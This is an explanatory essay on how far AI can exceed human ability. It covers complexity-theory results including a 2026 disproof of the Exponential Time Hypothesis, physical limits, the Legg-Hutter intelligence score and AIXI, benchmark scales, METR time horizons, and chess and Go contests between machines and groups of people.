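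Complexity theory is a decent guide to which tasks will stay difficult for everyone, but it gives no reason to think that the best possible performance is close to the human level. Under the theory, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer is hard, and programmers find the same in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore seems to go too far when it argues that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, on the grounds that it mainly concerns how fully general, deterministic methods behave as problems grow without limit.

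### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, hard problems might take only slightly more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made a much stronger conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values to a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition has up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially. The conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that exponential growth is unavoidable, with every method needing at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

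The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its models on 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic announced another the same day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm even counts the solutions, in a time of about 2 to the power

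C × n × log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn however small c is. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise experts to study the result.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. It converts the counting problem into a sum over a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Calculating the sum directly would mean trying every combination of bits. The algorithm instead takes the requirement that two nodes agree on their shared string and rewrites it as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats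 the process on the smaller network.

Each extra level of this process squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Squaring K doubles log K, so two levels make log K four times as large and halve the exponent per bit, which is why √(log n) appears in the running time. The gain comes entirely from a better strategy, with no increase in computing power.

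But √(log n) grows so slowly that the algorithm is unusable in practice. At a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent would be only 3% below n even if C were 1. Majdoddin calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm beats the best older ones. In the most favourable case, and with the paper's own improvements, the problem must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the number of variables must reach 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. The paper also shows, using a simplified measure of the computation required, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat the older ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

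The theoretical consequences are larger, but they vary by problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists other problems that now have subexponential algorithms. One is Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. Researchers can translate it into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. If the chosen points must also form one connected piece, a natural translation needs about n log n variables for a network of n points. The exponent in the running time is then roughly n × √(log n) × log log n, which is worse than n. For similar reasons, according to Computational Complexity, the new result doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, and the best algorithms for it still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The result therefore doesn't change the commenter's worry about circuit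 design.

Hundreds of published results relied on the hypothesis to show that a problem has no faster algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of these results still hold in nearly the same form under a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. For 3-SAT, this conjecture rules out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent of n raised to a power below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithm doesn't violate it, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. For finding a closed tour of a network that has no crossing links, the old hypothesis ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the 1990 conjecture still rules out n^0.49. Some questions are open again, though, including several in *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* about how much computation accurate approximation requires.

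The disproof shows the risk of treating a conjecture about hardness as a limit on AI. Researchers had built on this one for over 25 years, though not all of them believed it. Williams told the news agency AFP that he had long been a prominent sceptic and felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). He thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computing in a great many settings, while Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately.

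Only a proof that no faster method exists can show with certainty that a superintelligence won't find one. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such proofs as far beyond current techniques if they must cover computers in general and rely on no unproved assumptions. AI has begun to produce proofs for more restricted kinds of computation. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant on 23 November. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but the new result, as NDTV explains, is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a polynomial number of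 steps.

A day later OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 2.25. Multiplying two n × n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps, and no future system can lower that exponent within the same model of arithmetic. Since neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, this also limits how efficiently AI can run.

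Whether P equals NP is still open. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of results too dangerous to publish, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. After the November results, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far away (quoted in Root.cz).

### Distance, energy, chaos and waiting

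Genewein and colleagues stress that AI far beyond human level would still not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Some limits are physical and apply however well a system thinks.

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. In that time, a system that thinks a million times faster than a person would do as much thinking as a person does in 18 hours. If its parts were on different continents, they would work more like colleagues who write each other letters than like a single mind. The system could avoid most of the delay if all its parts were in one building, where signals take about a microsecond.

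Energy sets a looser limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ simple operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, over 200 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because each operation involves many bits, but engineers still have a lot of room to make chips more efficient. The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that much more efficient hardware is possible. All eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, the output of some 160 large power stations.

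Prediction has a harder limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and making them a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40 days. As with the search tree, each multiplication adds only a fixed amount. The real atmosphere is probably less predictable than this, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Many meteorologists therefore expect detailed forecasts to fail after about two weeks, however good the measurements are.

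A superintelligence could get around some limits on prediction by relying less on forecasts. A pilot can land in gusty wind without predicting the gusts, because she corrects the plane's course after each one.

Experiments also take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years lasts at least five years, whoever designs it. If a ten-year research project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to four years, making it only 2.5 times faster.

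Better strategy can also shorten the wait. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, each test takes a week, and a laboratory can test a mixture of drops from several samples. Testing the samples one at a time could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. Repeatedly testing a mixture of half the samples that could still contain the virus takes ten weeks.

With enough equipment to run ten tests at once, the laboratory can finish in a single week. It gives each sample a ten-digit binary number and, for each digit position, makes a mixture from all the samples that have a 1 there. It tests the ten mixtures together, and each result gives one digit of the infected sample's number. No designer, however intelligent, can avoid that week of testing unless existing records or an accurate simulation already contain the answer.

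## Measuring one agent across many classes of problems

A millionfold gain in speed helps a great deal with code-breaking but much less with long-range weather forecasting, so a system could be far ahead of humanity at one task and barely ahead at another. Whether it is better overall depends on which tasks we include and how much weight we give each one. Theorists have proposed a score that covers every task a computer could set, but nobody can calculate it. Evaluators use large collections of real tests, which give usable numbers but cover only part of what people do.

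### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compares psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condenses them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. One head is always the best guess with fair coins, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

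The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
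- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum would have no limit. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

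*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that simple tasks matter more. An environment whose description is 1,000 bits longer than another's gets about 10³⁰¹ times less weight, so a large lead over humanity in medicine or chip design might hardly change a system's score.

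The weights favour generality, as Legg and Hutter intended. Deep Blue gets nearly all its reward from chess, which is fairly complex and so carries little weight, and its score is very low. They argue that it would be beaten by a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would play chess badly but do something useful in a huge number of simple environments. They don't know how well people would score, but suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with people, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

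### AIXI, the highest possible scorer

AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. It updates these probabilities after each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible course of future actions and responses and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that it needs no separate rule for when to explore, because useful information raises the reward it expects later.

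Nobody can build AIXI or compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for every environment would require a general way to tell which programs stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated the score by generating environments from random programs in a tiny programming language and averaging each agent's rewards across them. Computable versions of AIXI improve with more computing power, according to Genewein and colleagues, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

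AIXI has the best average performance across environments, but it isn't the best in every one. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better than AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a method of learning, so a trained language model can be fairly compared only with AIXI after it has seen the same training data.

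A group of people that agrees on each action counts as a single agent, so researchers could in principle use the score to compare a machine with all of humanity. AIXI would score at least as high as humanity, but this doesn't show that people can build a machine that would.

### How a change of one bit can reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The language's formal counterpart is the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines give them slightly different complexities.

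| Environment | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | Complexity and weight, first machine | Complexity and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 7 bits, 1/128 |

On the first machine, A scores 1.0/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64, or 0.266, and B scores 0.8/4 + 1.0/16 + 1.0/64, or 0.278, so B is ahead. On the second machine, A leads 0.508 to 0.439, although both agents behave as before. A scores higher whenever the first environment has more than four times the combined weight of the other two.

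Each complexity changed by only one bit. It is a general theorem that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that an ideal predictor's number of mistakes on a computable sequence is at most the sequence's complexity, so a different machine raises that limit by at most a constant. The Legg-Hutter score, however, has complexity in an exponent. If one environment's description becomes ten bits shorter and another's ten bits longer, their relative weight changes by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

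Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of machine for the score can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, or any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest. For example, someone could favour an agent that always presses the left button by designing a machine whose shortest program describes an environment that rewards only pressing left. That environment then has nearly all the weight.

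An odd machine can also ruin AIXI's own decisions. It might make AIXI almost certain that departing from some routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would then keep to the routine and never find out that the belief was false.

Nobody would choose such machines for a serious comparison, and Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But there is no agreed way to decide which machines are reasonable. Leike notes in his thesis that requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test meant for systems beyond human intelligence, faces this problem in practice because it uses a language model as the reference machine. With Qwen3-14B, 51 of the 107 valid questions qualified for the test, but with the smaller Qwen3-8B only 32 did.

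### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems that seem to rule out general superiority. They showed that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if every problem counts equally and no method examines the same candidate twice.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds the first coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second try in two, and on the third try in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. Opening the boxes from right to left gives the same counts, and so does any rule that chooses the next box based on what was in the earlier ones.

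If all problems count equally, nearly all of them are noise. For a problem that consists of a million yes-or-no questions, the full list of answers takes a million bits, and fewer than one such list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that. The rest have essentially no pattern to learn. A sceptic might conclude from the theorems that a machine that beats people at some problems must lose to them at others, but the theorems also imply that, averaged equally over all problems, people are no better than lions or a program that guesses at random.

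The problems people care about have patterns. A hiker in fog who wants to reach a summit can walk uphill, because neighbouring points on a real hillside have similar heights. If every point had a random height, walking downhill would work just as well. A system can therefore be better than people at every kind of problem that has the patterns of the real world, and worse only at problems that nobody will ever face.

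The theorems show that every advantage depends on some assumption about the world. A system that learned from one set of regularities may lose its lead where they no longer hold. The Legg-Hutter score also depends on an assumption, because its weights favour environments with short descriptions.

### A higher score or a win on every task

In the example with three environments, each agent led on one of the machines because each scored higher than the other in at least one environment. If B had also earned 1.0 in the first environment, it would have matched or beaten A in all three and led on both machines. An agent that dominates another in this way leads under any weights, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect which agent ranks higher.

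Over all computable environments, though, no agent can dominate another that behaves differently, because the better agent's choice always leads to a worse result in some environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player has settled on "Yes". But the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying "No".

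Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI. It also means that no system could be better than humanity at every conceivable task, since some task would always favour humans. The claim that a system surpasses humanity in all respects therefore makes sense only for a limited set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that gives the interesting tasks more weight.

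### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI models. Most become useless within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale using 1,324 scores. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

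σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through 0.5 when C equals D. In their results GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula predicts about 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models link the tests they did take.

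The method can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right on even the hardest benchmark. Models with capabilities of 6 and 7 would score 99.97% and 99.995% on the benchmark above, a difference far too small to measure. The method also has its own version of the reference-machine problem. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. A single score also doesn't show specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

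Epoch AI, the research group where several of these researchers work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI admits that a value on this index is "an abstract number" and translates it back into expected benchmark scores.

In August 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added nine human tiers to the scale, from the average person to committees of experts, in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). The lab had to replace the single number with one for each of four skills, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

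| Skill | Best models compared with people, August 2026 | Projection if recent trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every tier, including committees | None needed |
| Long practical tasks, such as programming | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with one expert by spring 2027 |
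| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, as nobody had run them on the best models | None made |

In the first row, models score above groups of experts, but the lab warns that these tests mostly reward breadth of recall. On the chemistry part of one test, experts answered 43% of the questions correctly and the best model answered 81%. Every model on this axis since 2023 scores above all the human tiers, yet nobody would claim that a 2023 model could outperform a research group.

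The committee scores are another weakness. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the lab assumed that a committee is at least as good as each of its members at every skill. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the advantage of groups is assumed rather than measured. Four of the ten statistical runs also placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles but were about to pass every tier on practical tasks.

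### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to this human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, however long the system itself takes.

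The human times come from individuals. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, METR paid people extra for speed or success, gave them up to eight hours and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task counts as four hours long. In that study the horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

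Models have since improved beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or longer, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

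A field of 20,000 experts working for ten years puts in about 400 million hours, at 2,000 hours per person per year. This is 25 million times METR's 16-hour limit, or between 24 and 25 doublings. If each doubling took seven months, reaching that total would take about 14 years. If each took four months, roughly the pace that Ho and colleagues' index implied in 2025, it would take about eight.

This shouldn't be treated as a forecast of when AI will overtake a research field, because hours of work aren't interchangeable. Twenty thousand people can't write a sonnet 20,000 times faster than one person, and nobody lives long enough to carry out a large clinical research programme alone. Human completion times also exist only for tasks that somebody has finished, so the time horizon can show that a system does what a person can do, but it can't measure performance on tasks that nobody has been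 able to finish.

To adapt it, evaluators could give the same tasks to teams of different sizes and record how long each team took. They would then know which tasks larger teams finish faster, and could compare a system's results with those of a team of ten or a hundred as well as those of one expert.

### Percentile levels and jagged profiles

The percentile scale of Morris and colleagues compares a system with skilled adults one at a time, so a system at its top level doesn't necessarily outperform a group. Suppose the best individual solves 70 of 100 problems, and a team of ten specialists with different knowledge solves 95 together. A system that solves 80 does better than every individual but much worse than the team.

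A single level can also hide large weaknesses. If a system reaches the 99th percentile in eight of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and the 20th in the other two, its average is the 83rd percentile, yet most people beat it in those two. A profile that gives a separate result for each faculty shows such weaknesses. Researchers call the profile of 2026 systems jagged because these systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues, who cite a 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues on this point, expect that future progress may be just as uneven.

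Vision is a clear example. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from Scale Labs and the startup Elorian, has 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who holds unspoken power in a room. In October 2026, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. About 94% of the models' errors came from missing something visible, and 5% came from faulty reasoning.

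Ability is also uneven within vision. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can imagine how a scene changes when something in it moves. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on one of the two parts, but people beat all the general models without special training on the other. The comparison is only rough because the people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People were right on 84% of questions where the movement made no difference to the answer, but on only 68.5% where it did, and they struggled to judge distances in centimetres.

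Profiles are more informative than levels for comparing a machine with humanity, because a group can assign each job to whoever does it best. In each faculty, the group can do at least as well as its best member, if it can identify that member. A machine with two weak faculties would have to make up for them in some other way, such as by using a second program. A fair comparison would require measuring the group's profile directly, which the usual human baselines don't do. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, *VISTA* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game separately. The human standard for each game level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it.

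### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do. Humanity's First Exam, which Google released in November 2026, measures how reliably a model handles easy ones. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions in text and images that cover 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model has to answer correctly every time, including on slight variations.

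According to Google, the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. Even a modest error rate can make a model much less likely to succeed on every try than to succeed at least once. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent tries, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

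Whether an agent's ceiling or floor matters more depends on whether its answers can be checked. If Lean can check a proof, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 50 independent attempts, and its failures use up only computing time. But in a 50-step job that nobody checks and a single error ruins, a model that is 98% reliable at each step will finish correctly only 36% of the time.

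Groups of people become more reliable by checking each other's work. Three people who are each right 96% of the time and make independent mistakes reach 99.5% by majority vote. Three copies of one model gain much less if they make the same mistakes. A system could therefore beat every expert's best work and still be less dependable than an organisation. Google's exam doesn't test this because it compares models with the correct answers, not with teams. Evaluators could use its method of repeated tries and variants to test both models and teams.

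### What a test against a research field would need

Evaluators would have to draw tasks at random from an agreed list to test a claim about virtually all tasks. Existing tests often select tasks in ways that favour either people or models. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which will make models look weak, while a test of problems that experts have failed to solve would do the same to people.

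The evaluation would also need many tasks. To conclude with 95% confidence that a system would beat the group on at least 95% of all tasks on the list, evaluators would need to test it on 59 randomly chosen tasks and see it win every one. A system that wins only 95% of tasks has a 4.8% chance of winning all 59. If 20,000 experts worked for ten years on each task, the human side would take 11.8 million person-years.

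The tasks would also need to be hard enough that the two sides couldn't both reach the maximum score. Designing a faster algorithm or a lighter bridge has no obvious maximum, and neither does a direct contest, which is one reason chess players use Elo ratings. For each task, the evaluators would have to set the people's tools and the time limit in advance, let the group organise itself well, and repeat the system's attempts to see how reliable it is.

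Smaller groups would make this affordable. Researchers have already compared AI with small teams, for instance on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems. Evaluators could run groups of 1, 5, 25 and 125 people and measure how much each fivefold increase improves the result. Extrapolating to about 16,000 people would require assuming that the trend holds for three more fivefold steps, although groups of that size have coordination problems that a group of 125 does not. A third set of trials, in which the group works with the system, would serve as the redundancy test.

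A cheaper substitute would be to train a system only on material from before 2011, give it a problem that a research field worked on from 2011 to 2020, and compare its results with the field's. The researchers have already done their ten years of work, with tools close to those in Genewein and colleagues' baseline. But real fields divide their effort among many problems and often duplicate work, so they achieve less than a well-coordinated group of the same size could. The system would also have far less text to learn from than current models do, and one later document accidentally left in the training data could reveal the answer.

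## Evidence from strategic games

A full test against a research field would take millions of person-years. A game of chess or Go takes a few hours and the rules determine the result, so there is much more evidence about games than about research. Games also have a common measure of strength. Chess organisers use Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A gap of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a gap of 400 predicts 91%.

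### One player against 50,000

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game against the World Team, which anyone with an internet connection could join. The two sides played about one move a day. Four players aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft (1999), which ran the event, counted more than 50,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

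Far fewer people did the serious analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the usual vote at about 5,000 and estimates that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the official recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 regular analysts worked on the game's online forum. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, collected their ideas in a public tree of moves and replies. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, this tree let the team focus its attention and settle arguments. Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten Krush easily, but the team she coordinated could still have drawn with correct play at move 54, when it chose a losing move.

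This organisation mattered because voting alone is a poor way to find difficult moves. If 101 voters each independently have a 40% chance of choosing the better of two moves, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an online crowd that voted without this kind of help.

The 1999 game was an imperfect test of one mind against many. Both sides had computers, Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players, and he later admitted that he had read the World Team's forum during the game. The team suspected people of voting more than once, and one member showed that he could supply 5% of the votes by himself. Krush's recommendation for move 58 also arrived too late because of an email problem. The World Team's position was already lost in theory by then, but Marko and Haworth point out that Kasparov did not find the winning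 route when he analysed the game straight afterwards, so a better defence might still have saved the team.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player of his time, drew a similar game against 143,000 people. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) notes that the crowd again had expert advisers. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Carlsen thought the crowd had played soundly but not very adventurously. The two games suggest that a large, well-advised group plays at roughly the level of the best individual, perhaps a little below.

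In May 2017, AlphaGo beat a team of five Chinese professionals who had all won international titles. They discussed their moves with each other and resigned after 254 moves. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in the same week. The team played only one game and had to agree on every move within a shared time limit, so it isn't clear that they were stronger together than Ke Jie was alone. Go also gives a group little work to divide, because every move affects the rest of the board.

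### AlphaZero's judgement against Stockfish's search

A chess program, or engine, must examine possible continuations and judge the positions they lead to. Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, used alpha–beta search and judged positions by features that experts had chosen, such as king safety. AlphaZero used a neural network instead. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, which indicates whether the move is worth examining, and estimates the final result. The search mostly examines moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far.

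The network began with random settings and learned entirely from games that AlphaZero played against itself. After each game, training moved the network's probabilities closer to the choices the search had made and its estimates closer to the actual result. The better network improved the next searches, which gave it better examples to learn from.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with one minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, 875 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight against Elmo, a champion program that also examined 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero.

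These speeds understate how much computing AlphaZero needed, because running a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's hand-written formula. The two engines also ran on different hardware, and critics thought Stockfish's small memory allocation had weakened it.

AlphaZero's judgement also took a lot of computation to develop. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games during that time, a total of 20,000 chip-hours. In effect, AlphaZero did much of its searching in advance and stored what it had learned in the network. Search and strategy are therefore not entirely separate, since a system that can practise can turn large amounts of search into better strategy. The two also work well together. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network while keeping its fast search.

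*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game but trained a separate network each time, so the network that beat Stockfish at chess couldn't play Go.

### Draws and solved games

AlphaZero's 64% score against Stockfish in chess corresponds to an Elo lead of 100 points, while its 91% score in shogi corresponds to a lead of about 400. Some of this difference may come from draws, which are common in high-level chess and rare in shogi. Silver and colleagues note that draws tend to compress the rating scale. If a new engine wins two of 100 games against an old one and draws the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of only seven points, even if its play is much better.

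In 2007, after calculations that began in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. As in noughts and crosses, nothing can beat perfect play. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, came close to that standard. He lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years, and in 1994 he drew all six of his games against Schaeffer's program before illness forced him to withdraw.

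Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect perfect play to lead to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the change to players making far fewer mistakes. Frequent draws make differences between very strong players hard to detect, but chess still separates engines from people, because even the best people make mistakes that an engine can exploit.

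### Do people still make chess engines stronger?

In centaur chess, a person and a chess program play together as one side. For some years, people clearly made these partnerships stronger. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess) who also had chess programs. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were good at getting several programs to investigate a position and at deciding which one to trust.

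Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how chess engines became so strong that choosing between them stopped being useful. Choosing became useful again once engines worked on different principles, as Stockfish and AlphaZero did, but a program now makes the choice.

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because players have days for each move and may use engines. Before engines were strong, its top events had clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a correspondence player. A post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* reports 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, which began in 2022, and 136 draws and one win in a qualifying event that began in 2024.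 The loser of that one game had made a mistake by playing a move that wasn't among the engine's top five suggestions. This was the only visible human contribution in either event.

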